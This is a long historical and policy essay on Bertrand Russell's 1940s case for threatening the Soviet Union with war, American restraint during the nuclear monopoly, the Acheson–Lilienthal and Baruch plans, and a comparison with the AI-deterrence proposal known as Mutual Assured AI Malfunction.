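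The letter to Marseille is by far the harshest of these statements. Russell expected a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but thought it would be worth fighting anyway. "Communism must be wiped out," he wrote. Blitz attributes the tone partly to the Berlin blockade. The dates only partly support this, because the Soviet Union had begun to obstruct traffic to the city that spring but did not close the land routes until June.

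### Whether this was a call for preventive war

Perkins and Blitz largely agree about what Russell said but disagree about whether to call it preventive war. Perkins distinguishes urging war outright from urging war unless the Soviets agreed to international controls. He thinks Russell publicly did only the second, between 1945 and 1947, when Russell expected the Soviets to agree. Perkins calls this a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz calls it a "conditional threat of war" and denies that it was preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty because he wants a confession, not an execution.

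Blitz is right that Russell wanted agreement more than war, so the journalist I. F. Stone was unfair to sum up Russell's advice as dropping one more bomb on Russia before it was too late. But Russell meant the threat seriously. "You can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called," he told the BBC in 1959. If the Soviets had refused, the West would have started a war against a country that had not attacked it, to avoid a worse one later. That fits the usual definition of preventive war, including the one Blitz uses.

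Blitz also argues that Russell's principles allowed war only in self-defence against real aggression. The Cavalcade article is hard to reconcile with this. As Perkins summarises it, Russell set four conditions for a justified war: a state refused to join the world government and could not be persuaded peacefully, the world government was democratic, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, and its purpose was to make future wars less likely. None required the Soviet Union to have attacked anyone. Russell added that a "casus belli", a reason for declaring war, "would not be difficult to find".

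The philosopher Douglas Lackey goes further and argues that the condition hardly mattered, because no government would give up its sovereignty on demand. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its freedom to arm and make war, and would have let it stay socialist. Stalin probably valued sovereignty mostly for that freedom, but demanding that he give it up was still demanding less than surrender. In his later reply to Blitz, Perkins says he does not much mind whether people call the policy preventive war, as long as they understand what Russell proposed.

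Perkins thinks it matters a lot morally whether Russell expected the threat to work, because someone who expects the other side to give way is not knowingly choosing war. But Russell judged policies by their consequences, and by that standard his expectation matters less than it seems.

Suppose the Soviets had a 40% chance of refusing the ultimatum, that refusal would always lead to war, and that either agreement or an early war would remove the danger of a later one. If the later war would be ten times as destructive as the early one, the ultimatum reduces expected destruction whenever the chance of a later war without it is above 4%. If the chance of refusal is 90%, that threshold rises only to 9%. Someone who accepted these premises could keep recommending the threat even after they stopped expecting it to work, which is roughly what Russell did in the spring of 1948.

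The argument is weakest in assuming that the early war would be much less destructive than the later one. If both would be equally bad, an ultimatum with a 90% chance of refusal makes sense only if the later war is more than 90% likely. Russell told audiences that an early war might be short, but he told Marseille that it would ruin Western Europe. American planners had no grounds for expecting a short war. According to Holloway, a committee set up by the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win the war.

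### Russell's denials and admission

The dispute about Russell's views began with the Westminster School talk. In the talk he urged the West to arm and hoped that the Soviets would see they could not win a war. When someone asked afterwards about Britain's chances of surviving a war, Russell answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in" there were three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said that the choice between the other two was clear.

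Within two days The Observer ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb", and the Daily Worker, a communist newspaper, ran "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". Russell replied in The Observer that he had not urged immediate war, but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make that clear to the Soviets. When he corrected the text for publication, he had the words about Russian policy italicized.

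Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered decades afterwards Russell calling for a nuclear attack on humanitarian grounds. Blitz suggests that Lawson had forgotten the condition and the part of the talk about avoiding war. Lawson replied that Russell expected Soviet policy to continue, so the condition made no practical difference. The talk partly supports Lawson, since Russell also said there was "singularly little hope" of creating a world armed force by agreement, and that the Western alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world". Perkins thinks Russell may have had in mind Western strength and decades of re-education, since Russell went on to describe how to re-educate the Russians.

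Russell's later statements are hard to reconcile:

- In 1951 he wrote to the New Statesman that he had once hoped threats might induce the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan.
- In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".
- In 1954 the Saturday Review printed his letter to Marseille, with his permission.
- In 1959 the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," he replied, but he then said that he had not advocated a nuclear war.
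- In his 1969 autobiography he said that he had forgotten making the threat until Marseille reminded him.

Russell can hardly have forgotten the whole policy, because his 1953 denial referred readers to the 1951 letter in which he had admitted it. Perkins suspects that Russell had forgotten the Marseille letter, and then blamed his memory for everything to draw attention away from what the letter said. By 1954 he was becoming a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, and the letter was embarrassing. Blitz thinks that Russell grew tired of explaining the difference between threatening war and advocating it. Neither can prove his explanation. The denials of 1948 to 1953 are accurate if "preventive war" means attacking without first offering terms, but readers who did not know that distinction would have misunderstood them.

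### Objections at the time

Albert Einstein shared Russell's hope for a world government but not his method. He wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, to set up the organisation without it while still working to bring it in. Blitz rightly objects that this would have left the main problem unsolved, but such a government could at least have been set up without a war.

In "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which Blitz quotes, the American diplomat George Kennan argued that tactless threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down even when that would be sensible, so other governments should make demands it could meet without losing much prestige. Stalin's stubbornness at the London conference of 1945 had already suggested as much. Kennan also thought that Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because they believed communism would eventually win. If he was right,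 a later war was much less certain than the advocates of an early one assumed.

Russell defended his position by pointing to the 1930s. He had supported appeasing Hitler and now thought he had been wrong, because each concession had encouraged larger demands. He believed that Stalin had taken Hitler's place and that only firmness would stop him. That reasoning justified resisting Soviet expansion more than it justified an ultimatum. Kennan also wanted firm resistance but saw no need to threaten war over inspections. Blitz notes that Russell never publicly answered Kennan.

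The physicist Patrick Blackett argued that atomic bombs were not an altogether different kind of weapon and did not demand drastically new political treatment, according to *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), The Spectator's review of his book on the subject. On that view, neither an ultimatum nor a world government was worth the risk of war. The review described the book as a defence of the Soviet position at the United Nations.

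Many on the British left were appalled. Reynolds News called Russell a "prophet of despair" and said his ideas were worthy only of a caveman. Bone, who has edited Russell's papers, recounts that Kingsley Martin, the editor of the New Statesman, argued with him at a public discussion in May 1948. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted by 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war, and he resigned. He had made the statements on an American lecture tour that autumn, more than a year after the Soviet test. Only 50 of the club's 422 members attended the meeting.

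Russell did not think the label applied to him. In his Nobel Prize speech a few weeks later, he recommended that cities build pools full of mechanical sharks for people who craved excitement. He said that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with the sharks.

### What the US government decided

The US government planned for atomic war but did not decide to start one. Holloway describes how atomic bombing became the central element of American strategy for a war against the Soviet Union. In 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president, set the policy in two papers. NSC 30 required the armed forces to plan for using atomic weapons in a war but left the decision to use them to the president. NSC 20/4 covered American aims towards the Soviet Union and ways to achieve them short of war. Neither paper provided for attacking the Soviet Union to stop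 it from building a bomb.

Perkins treats the Pentagon as more warlike than Russell was, because between 1946 and 1950 it drew up secret plans, such as Broiler and Trojan, that included surprise nuclear attacks. Military staffs routinely plan for wars they do not want, so these plans show that officers had thought about how to strike first, not that they recommended doing so.

American officials explicitly rejected starting a war only after the US had lost its monopoly on the bomb. In early 1950 Truman asked for a review of American aims in peace and war in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. *NSC-68*, a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that the State Department's Policy Planning Staff took on the work. The staff finished the paper, NSC 68, in April. They acknowledged that some Americans favoured "a deliberate decision to go to war" but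 wrote that most found the idea unacceptable.

They gave moral and political reasons, which Blitz quotes. The American people would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans would doubt that the government had seriously tried to reach a peaceful settlement. Even more people in Western Europe would doubt it, especially after a Soviet occupation in which, they expected, the Soviets would kill articulate opponents. Victory would therefore leave the United States with little support for building a new international order, and hardly closer to winning the argument with communism. This answers Russell, who wanted an early war, if one had to come, so that the winners could create such an order.

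Historians disagree about how seriously the US government considered preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars have realised. Betts and Dülffer, two of his reviewers for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, thought he pressed the point too hard. Trachtenberg's best-known essay on the subject, "A Wasting Asset", covers 1949 to 1954, and Buhite and Hamel's "War for Peace" covers 1945 to 1955, less than half of which falls within the American nuclear monopoly. Evidence that officials were tempted by preventive war in the early 1950s doesn't show that they were tempted before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

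The most often quoted public calls by American officials also came after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke in favour of going to war to secure peace, and the government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson, the air force general who ran the Air War College, called for an attack on Soviet atomic sites and lost his command. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the Korean War had begun, but the United States still had far more atomic weapons. Matthews and Anderson wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared, whereas Groves and Russell had hoped to keep the Soviet Union from getting a bomb at all.

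## Whether earlier pressure could have prevented the Soviet bomb

The people who wanted to use the American monopoly before it ended assumed that pressure could have kept the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. No document can prove or disprove this, because nobody tried it. But the claim depends on six premises, and there is evidence about each of them:

- The United States knew in time that a Soviet bomb was coming, and could find the plants.
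- It had enough bombs and aircraft to carry out a threat.
- Stalin had good reason to believe that it would.
- He would have given in.
- The United States could have made the result last.
- As far as anyone could judge at the time, all this would have cost less than living with a Soviet bomb.

A surprise attack would not have required Stalin to believe a threat or accept demands, but it would have depended even more on finding the nuclear plants.

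An argument with this many premises can be weak even if each one is plausible. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be less than 2%. The premises are not independent, since a larger stockpile would also have made a threat more believable. But they all had to be true at the same time, and between 1945 and 1949 some became more likely while others became less likely.

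### Finding the plants in time

The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb until after the Soviets had tested one. A president who believed this estimate in 1948 had little reason to start a war then, especially since the American stockpile was growing and he could expect the United States to be stronger later.

To stop the project by force, the United States would have had to destroy the reactor that made the plutonium or the plant that extracted it. American analysts learned of the reactor only from the debris of the bomb test, so the United States could not have targeted it before then. The analysts did know of the uranium works that received the calcium from Bitterfeld. Destroying those works in 1947 might have delayed the Soviets considerably, but doing so after the reactor had its fuel would have done much less to stop the first bomb.

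The war plans of the time were even less precise. Pincher, a 1946 plan, listed whole cities as targets because the planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to choose particular factories.

An ultimatum demanding inspection would have avoided part of this problem, because inspectors could have looked for the plants once they were in the country. It would still have had to come early enough, and before the Soviet test hardly anyone in Washington thought time was short.

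### How many bombs and bombers the United States had

Two series of figures for the American stockpile are in circulation. One comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner gives the other in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, for a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
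|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series are probably consistent, although Gartner's figures for 1947 and 1948 are more than twice the official ones. The official figures for 1946 to 1948 match mid-year counts. Gartner's figure for each year in the table is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. For 1948, the average of 50 and 170 is 110, and for 1949, the average of 170 and 299 rounds up to 235. Gartner's figures therefore seem to be year-end estimates based on the official counts. If the official figure for 1949 is also from mid-year, the United States had roughly 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

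Most of the early American atomic bombs were not ready to use. In spring 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. A year later, a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. The only such team was in the Pacific preparing for tests when the Berlin crisis began in March 1948. The United States probably could not have assembled 20 bombs in a month.

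Aircraft were scarce too. The bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds, and only specially modified B-29s could carry them. At the start of 1948 the air force had enough of these bombers for a single bomb group and had trained six crews for atomic missions. By January 1949 it had more than 120 modified bombers. General George Kenney, who led Strategic Air Command until 1948, thought a successful attack would take at least 200 bombs, all delivered at once. The United States probably did not have that many until the autumn of 1949.

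### What the Harmon Report expected from an attack

Trojan, the American war plan of early 1949, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The United States did not have that many bombs at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of six officers what such an attack would achieve. The committee submitted its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), on 12 May.

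They expected the attack to take about 30 days, kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, though not permanently. The Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country. For most people, the bombing would confirm what Soviet propaganda had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, mainly for lack of fuel.

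In reaching these conclusions, the committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. A January 1950 evaluation of a larger plan estimated that 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers would get through, although the evaluators admitted that they knew little about Soviet air defences. At those rates, about 93 to 113 of Trojan's 133 bombs would have arrived.

The air force and the navy were competing for money, and their reactions to the report reflected this. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, protested against its "unwarranted conclusions", while the head of the navy was delighted. The committee's pessimistic finding is more believable because its chairman, Hubert Harmon, was an air force general whose service had much to lose from it.

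Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet ability to make war, and they favoured using it early if war came. But they did not address whether bombing could stop the Soviet atomic project. Their appendices cover oil, steel, aircraft, electric power and railways, but have no separate section on atomic plants. A country can lose a third of its industry and still finish a project that has first claim on what remains. A few bombs on key atomic plants could have done more to stop the Soviet project than 133 bombs on cities, but nobody could say where all those plants were.

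### Whether Stalin had reason to believe a threat

After the war the United States sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army stayed in the middle of Europe. Pincher, an American war plan, counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellite countries against 17 Allied ones, and predicted that the Allies would lose most of the Continent. If Washington had threatened Moscow with atomic bombs, Stalin could have threatened to occupy Western Europe.

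American preparations did not look like those of a country about to attack. Truman held the defence budget to about $15 billion, although the chiefs of staff said they needed at least $30 billion. He sent B-29s to Britain during the Berlin blockade, but none could carry an atomic bomb. The first bombers that could did not arrive there until July 1949, after the blockade had ended. Truman also refused to hand any atomic bombs to the air force. The United States would have needed British airfields for most of an attack, and the British wanted a say in how it used them.

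A bluff might still have worked, because few people knew how small the arsenal was. When General Curtis LeMay asked in 1947 how many bombs there were, Groves replied that he forced himself to forget the number. Stalin could have overestimated the arsenal. But he told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and that there were not enough of them to decide a war. He may have been bluffing too, though he was right that there were too few.

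American weakness may also have encouraged Stalin to hurry. If the United States was too tired to fight in 1946 but would recover in a few years, the Soviet Union had a limited time to build a bomb safely. If it waited, it would have no bomb when it faced a stronger America. An American promise of future concessions would have been worth little, since the United States could break it once it had recovered.

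### How Stalin might have answered an ultimatum

The best available evidence of how Stalin reacted to American atomic power is his response to Hiroshima, which was to speed up the Soviet bomb project. Holloway cites an account in which Stalin told his officials that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger.

Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima doesn't show that he would have refused an ultimatum, because nobody had offered to leave the Soviet Union alone if it gave up its atomic project. He could be cautious. He withdrew from Iran in 1946, and he did not shoot at the transport aircraft during the Berlin airlift. But neither decision made him less able to resist the next American demand. Giving up the bomb would have left him permanently exposed, and he could not be sure that Washington would stop at one demand.

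The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how far nuclear weapons can make other states change their behaviour, and that nuclear crises depend heavily on the individuals and circumstances involved. The paper is about having more weapons than a rival, which is a smaller advantage than being the only country with any. But Stalin began the Berlin blockade while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. If that monopoly didn't stop him from challenging the Americans over West Berlin, it is hard to be confident that it would have made him give up a bomb project he thought his country's safety depended on.

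Stalin might also have agreed and then cheated. An ultimatum would have tempted him to do so, because a false promise would have given him the time he needed to build a bomb.

### Whether the result could have lasted

Inspectors with free access could have found a plutonium reactor, because it is large and needs a lot of cooling water. But they would also have found airfields and oil refineries as they searched the country. Stalin would have seen them as scouts for American bombers, and given the state of American target lists, that suspicion would have been reasonable. Each time he obstructed them, the United States would have had to decide whether to threaten war again.

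Occupying the Soviet Union would have been a more permanent solution, but the American government had no plan for it. In November 1947 Vandenberg complained that nobody had told the planners what a war was meant to achieve. They did not know whether to destroy Soviet industry, the armed forces, the Communist Party, or some combination, or whether the United States would then occupy and rebuild the country. Plans from the period assumed a war of three years or more.

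The remaining possibility was to bomb the plants again whenever the Soviets rebuilt them. If each attack delayed the project by two years, preventing a bomb for ten years would have taken five successful attacks in a row. If American intelligence had a 70% chance of finding the essential plants each time, the chance of five successes was about 17%. The odds would probably have worsened after the first attack, because the Soviets would have built underground and spread their plants out.

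### The cost as it looked at the time

A fair judgement of whether the United States should have attacked the Soviet Union in the 1940s has to use what people could reasonably have believed at the time. In 1948, a later war with atomic bombs on both sides seemed quite possible, and Truman could not have known that the Cold War would end without one. An attack looks like an enormous and needless crime now because that war never came, but its absence does not show that the risk was small.

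The comparison depends heavily on the early war's chance of success. Suppose that an early war would kill 10 million people and a later one 200 million. If the early war had a 50% chance of preventing the later one, it would reduce expected deaths whenever the risk of the later war was above 10%. With only a 20% chance, the risk would have to be above 25%. Some intelligent people in 1948 thought the risk was that high, but they had much less reason to believe that an early war would prevent a later one.

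A sum like this also treats killing people now as equivalent to failing to prevent deaths that may never happen, and it ignores the chance that an early war would make another one more likely. NSC 68, which rejected a surprise attack in 1950, gave a lot of weight to such considerations.

### Credits, trade and better security

The United States also had ways to press the Soviet Union without risking war, and it used some of them. It never granted the large post-war loan the Soviet government had asked for, and in 1948 it began to restrict exports of industrial goods. Neither measure stopped the bomb, and stricter versions probably wouldn't have either, because a government can protect a chosen project from a general shortage. If the atomic programme took 2% of a country's resources and sanctions reduced those resources by 5%, a dictator could maintain the programme in full and cut housing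 and food instead, as Stalin was quite willing to do.

Offering Stalin the loan in return for inspection might have been more useful than withholding it, because it would have given him something to gain. But he would have had to value the money more than the bomb, and his behaviour after Hiroshima suggests he did not.

Better security at Los Alamos was the cheapest of these measures and would have harmed nobody. Spying probably saved the Soviet project one to two years, so stopping all of it might have moved the test to 1950 or 1951. Adding the effects of several such measures together would be a mistake, however, because a bomb is ready only when its slowest part is. The following dates are invented, and "ore" is short for everything needed to obtain the material:

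| Case | Design ready | Ore ready | Bomb possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 1947 | 1949 | 1949 |
| Better security delays the design by two years | 1949 | 1949 | 1949 |
| Denial delays the ore by two years | 1947 | 1951 | 1951 |
| Both | 1949 | 1951 | 1951 |

Delaying the design by two years does not delay the bomb any further in this case, because the Soviets would otherwise have finished the design and spent those years waiting for ore. Together, the two measures delay the bomb by two years rather than four.

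Delays do add up when one step has to wait for another. A reactor cannot start without uranium metal, so a year lost in making the metal and another lost in repairing the reactor delay the plutonium by two years. But a government can also move people from parts of the project that are ahead to parts that are behind, and then even a delay to the slowest part sets the project back less than it first seems. Anyone who wants to slow a rival has to know which part is slowest, and American analysts did not know this about the Soviet Union.

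### Scholars' explanations for American restraint

In June 1946 Truman wrote himself a note to get plenty of atomic bombs and then "drop one on Stalin". The United States had about nine at the time. Truman did not act on the note, and it probably shows only that he was angry. Political scientists have tried to explain why the United States did not exploit its advantage, and George Quester wrote a book on the question, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000).

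Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start from the fact that a rapid gain in a state's power usually comes from its decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the state may try to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

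The Soviet case fits only partly. The Soviets hid their plants, but nobody doubted that they were trying to build a bomb, and no threat deterred them. *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro's later book, helps to explain why, arguing that a state is more likely to get the bomb if it is strong enough to inflict heavy losses on anyone who starts a preventive war. The Soviet Union, with its army in the middle of Europe, was about as able to do that as any state has been.

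Uncertainty about timing matters more in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016). In its model, one state watches another's programme through imperfect intelligence and, without an agreement, attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because the programme might fail by itself, but the watching state can be taken by surprise. The model closely fits the American position in August 1949.

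The United States might not have attacked even if it had known when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In the spring of 1950, when the Soviet Union had very few bombs and the United States had nearly 300, American officials considered a preventive war and rejected it. The wrong forecast could no longer explain their restraint, so the expected losses from a war and the moral objections to starting one seem to have mattered more. The forecast may explain why the government did not face the question sooner.

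### The best case for a missed opportunity

The most serious weakness in the argument that Washington could have done nothing is that the shortage of bombs was partly a choice. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. The country built seven in 1946 and four in 1947, according to the Department of Energy. Officials felt little urgency and did not want to stockpile a design they already considered out of date. Once they changed their minds, production rose to 43 bombs in 1948 and 123 in 1949.

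If the US government had decided in late 1945 to put keeping its nuclear monopoly above almost everything else, it might have had a hundred or more bombs by the end of 1947, along with the crews and bases to use them. The Soviet Union was exhausted, could not reach the United States with its bombers, and had not yet built a production reactor. Washington could then have offered a large loan, a guarantee against attack and a share in civil atomic energy in return for inspection, backed by a believable threat. Stalin had backed down before when the risks were high, so he might have accepted, or at least slowed the bomb project while he negotiated.

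The case for earlier pressure is stronger than the case for attacking in 1949, but it depends on many things having gone differently. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and a president who asked them to prepare for war against a recent ally would have needed a reason, which the official forecasts didn't provide. Stalin would also have seen the preparations and had every reason to work faster and hide his plants better, and the Soviet army would still have been in Germany.

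Delaying the Soviet bomb would have been much easier than preventing it. Tighter security or an attack on the uranium works might each have delayed the first test by a year or two, without Stalin giving in or anyone occupying Moscow. Prevention would have required pressure that worked and kept working for decades. Delay would still have been valuable, though less so than prevention. A test in 1951 instead of 1949 would have given the United States two more years without a nuclear rival, which might have made Stalin less willing to support the invasion of South Korea. After those two years, the United States would have faced the same problem again.

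### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal in AI policy for stopping a rival by force comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI threatens their survival whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. Rivals will therefore sabotage any such attempt, they argue, and because states know this, none will try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it largely exists already.

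The sabotage would start with spying. A state could then secretly damage a rival's training run so the finished model performs badly, or openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling and power systems of its data centres. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction. But mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons it already has, while MAIM is meant to deter it from building a capability it doesn't yet have. The argument in the 1940s over how to prevent a Soviet bomb is a closer precedent. They say Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but leave out the ultimatum he wanted to try first.

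Unlike Groves's idea, MAIM relies mainly on followers attacking the leader, and no follower tried this during the American monopoly. The Soviet Union had spies inside Los Alamos who might have been able to damage the work, but they copied it instead, unsurprisingly, since the two countries were then allies against Germany. But a government that gets inside a rival's AI company will have the same choice, and may well prefer to steal the model.

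MAIM also depends on rivals finding the project in time. Large data centres are easier to find than the Soviet reactor was, and Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could read the internal messages of most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in a phone or chat program. Critics doubt this would be enough, because outsiders may not be able to tell what a data centre is being used for or when a rival has reached superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this the "observability problem" of superintelligence deterrence.

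Both kinds of mistake in the nuclear models could therefore happen with AI. A state that waited for clear proof, as in Bas and Coe's model, might act too late, while one that acted without proof, as in Debs and Monteiro's, might attack a data centre that was doing nothing unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they do not rely on spying alone. They suggest that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a rival was keeping to its commitments. That could help reduce false alarms, but it requires governments to let a rival's inspection system into their most secret laboratories.

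The means of attack are much better than they were in 1949. A saboteur doesn't need 133 bombs or a modified B-29. Burying the data centres is the obvious defence, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost several hundred billion dollars, and not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Their argument is strongest while training needs a few enormous sites, and weaker once a model is finished, because the developer can keep copies of the weights in many places.

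It is less clear whether a rival would believe the threat. Secret sabotage takes few resources and carries little risk of war, so a state might carry it out. But if the victim thinks an ordinary fault ruined its training run, it learns nothing about what the saboteur will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few signs, but also say each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. A state could announce its general policy and hide the individual attacks, though a rival might doubt the announcement. An open missile strike would leave no doubt, but between the United States and China it would risk nuclear war, which is a stronger reason for restraint than any Truman had.

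Even a believable threat of sabotage could have the effect that Hiroshima had on Stalin, leading a government to move faster and hide its work. Under MAIM, a state would have to give up less than the Soviet Union would have under an ultimatum, because it could keep its existing AI and continue to develop it as long as it did not try for dominance. Both sides would also be under the same threat, so neither would have to accept permanent inferiority. But "dominance" would have to mean something that both could recognise. A company might regard using its models to speed up its own research as ordinary engineering, while a rival government regarded it as the start of an attempt at dominance.

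Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in an essay that defends deterrence as the best option. That may be true even if MAIM often fails, because the alternatives also have serious problems. A computer attack that ruins a training run would do far less harm than the war that Harmon's committee described, so it could be worth trying even with much lower odds of success. This holds only if the attacks stay limited. To help keep them limited, the original paper recommends building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would interpret each kind of attack.

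Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff created by threats of sabotage is not meant to last for decades, and they expect it to give states a reason to accept inspection. Its value therefore depends largely on whether rivals could agree on inspection before the threats stopped working. Governments tried to negotiate such an agreement over the bomb in 1946 and failed.

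## The failed attempt at international control in 1946

Between 1944 and 1946, some scientists and officials wanted to offer the Soviet Union a deal rather than threaten it. If it accepted international control of atomic energy, it would share in the knowledge, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. International control meant putting atomic weapons, and the materials and plants used to make them, under a body with authority over individual states. A version of this idea was official American policy by June 1946, but it had failed by the end of the year.

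### Bohr, Stimson and the first offers

In 1944, before the bomb was finished, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks. His memorandum to Roosevelt, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarise, warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". It did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to any bombs. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

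Bohr's timing was good. In 1944 the United States had no bombs to give up and Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme, so an agreement would have required smaller concessions from both. Telling Stalin about the project would also have revealed less than Roosevelt supposed, because Soviet spies were already reporting on it.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind several times about what to ask of the Soviet Union. In December 1944 he wanted concessions, such as more liberal government there, before the Americans shared anything. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he had given that up as hopeless. He now proposed a covenant in which the Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Some people at the cabinet meeting thought he wanted to give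 the Soviets the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the covenant ill thought-out because it had no safeguards or punishments. It was also lopsided, because a country that has promised not to use its bombs can break the promise in a day, while a country that has stopped its bomb project needs years to catch up.

Secretary of State Byrnes took up a more detailed plan by the science administrator Vannevar Bush that autumn, after the bomb had given him no advantage in negotiations in London. Countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors. Last, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

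### How the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme was to work

The United States now needed a proposal for the commission. Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the consultants, and Oppenheimer was the leading physicist. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March, less than ten weeks after Byrnes had created the committee.

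The consultants did not trust a simple ban on atomic weapons, and they thought that adding inspectors would not save it. In the chapter that appears in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed to change who was allowed to do the dangerous work:

1. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control uranium and thorium mining, run the plants that make fissile material, and do all research on atomic explosives.
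2. Countries and companies could do other research and run safer power reactors, under licence from the Authority.
3. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a large advantage.

The third rule was meant to protect everyone if the system collapsed. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would know it was preparing for war and could take over the plants on their own territory in response.

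The ownership rule also made violations easier to recognise. If no country may own a uranium plant, an inspector who finds a nationally owned one has found a violation and does not need to work out what the plant is for.

By spreading plants around the world, the scheme would have shortened the time a country needed to build a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but that one which seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants accepted this drawback because the scheme would also make the start of such an attempt visible.

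The consultants also relied on denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. They admitted that a country could reverse this with enough skill and equipment. Groves and some scientists attacked the idea soon after the report became public, and it has never worked as hoped. Without effective denaturing, the power reactors that the plan left under national control were more dangerous than the consultants assumed.

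In a later chapter, which Soviet officials could also read, the consultants tried to reassure Americans about the transition. They wrote that the monopoly would not last anyway, and that the big plants would stay in the United States while the Authority was being set up. If the plan broke down in that period, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

### What Baruch changed

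Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. On 14 June 1946 he presented a plan that kept the Authority they had proposed but reduced its role in mining and refining, which he wanted to leave mostly to private industry.

His main additions were about punishment. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that made or kept a bomb, separated material for one, seized an Authority plant, or obstructed the Authority's work. Zaidi and Dafoe say the punishment could include atomic attack. The speech does not mention atomic attack, but it leaves the severity of the penalties to the countries that would sign, so it does not rule it out.

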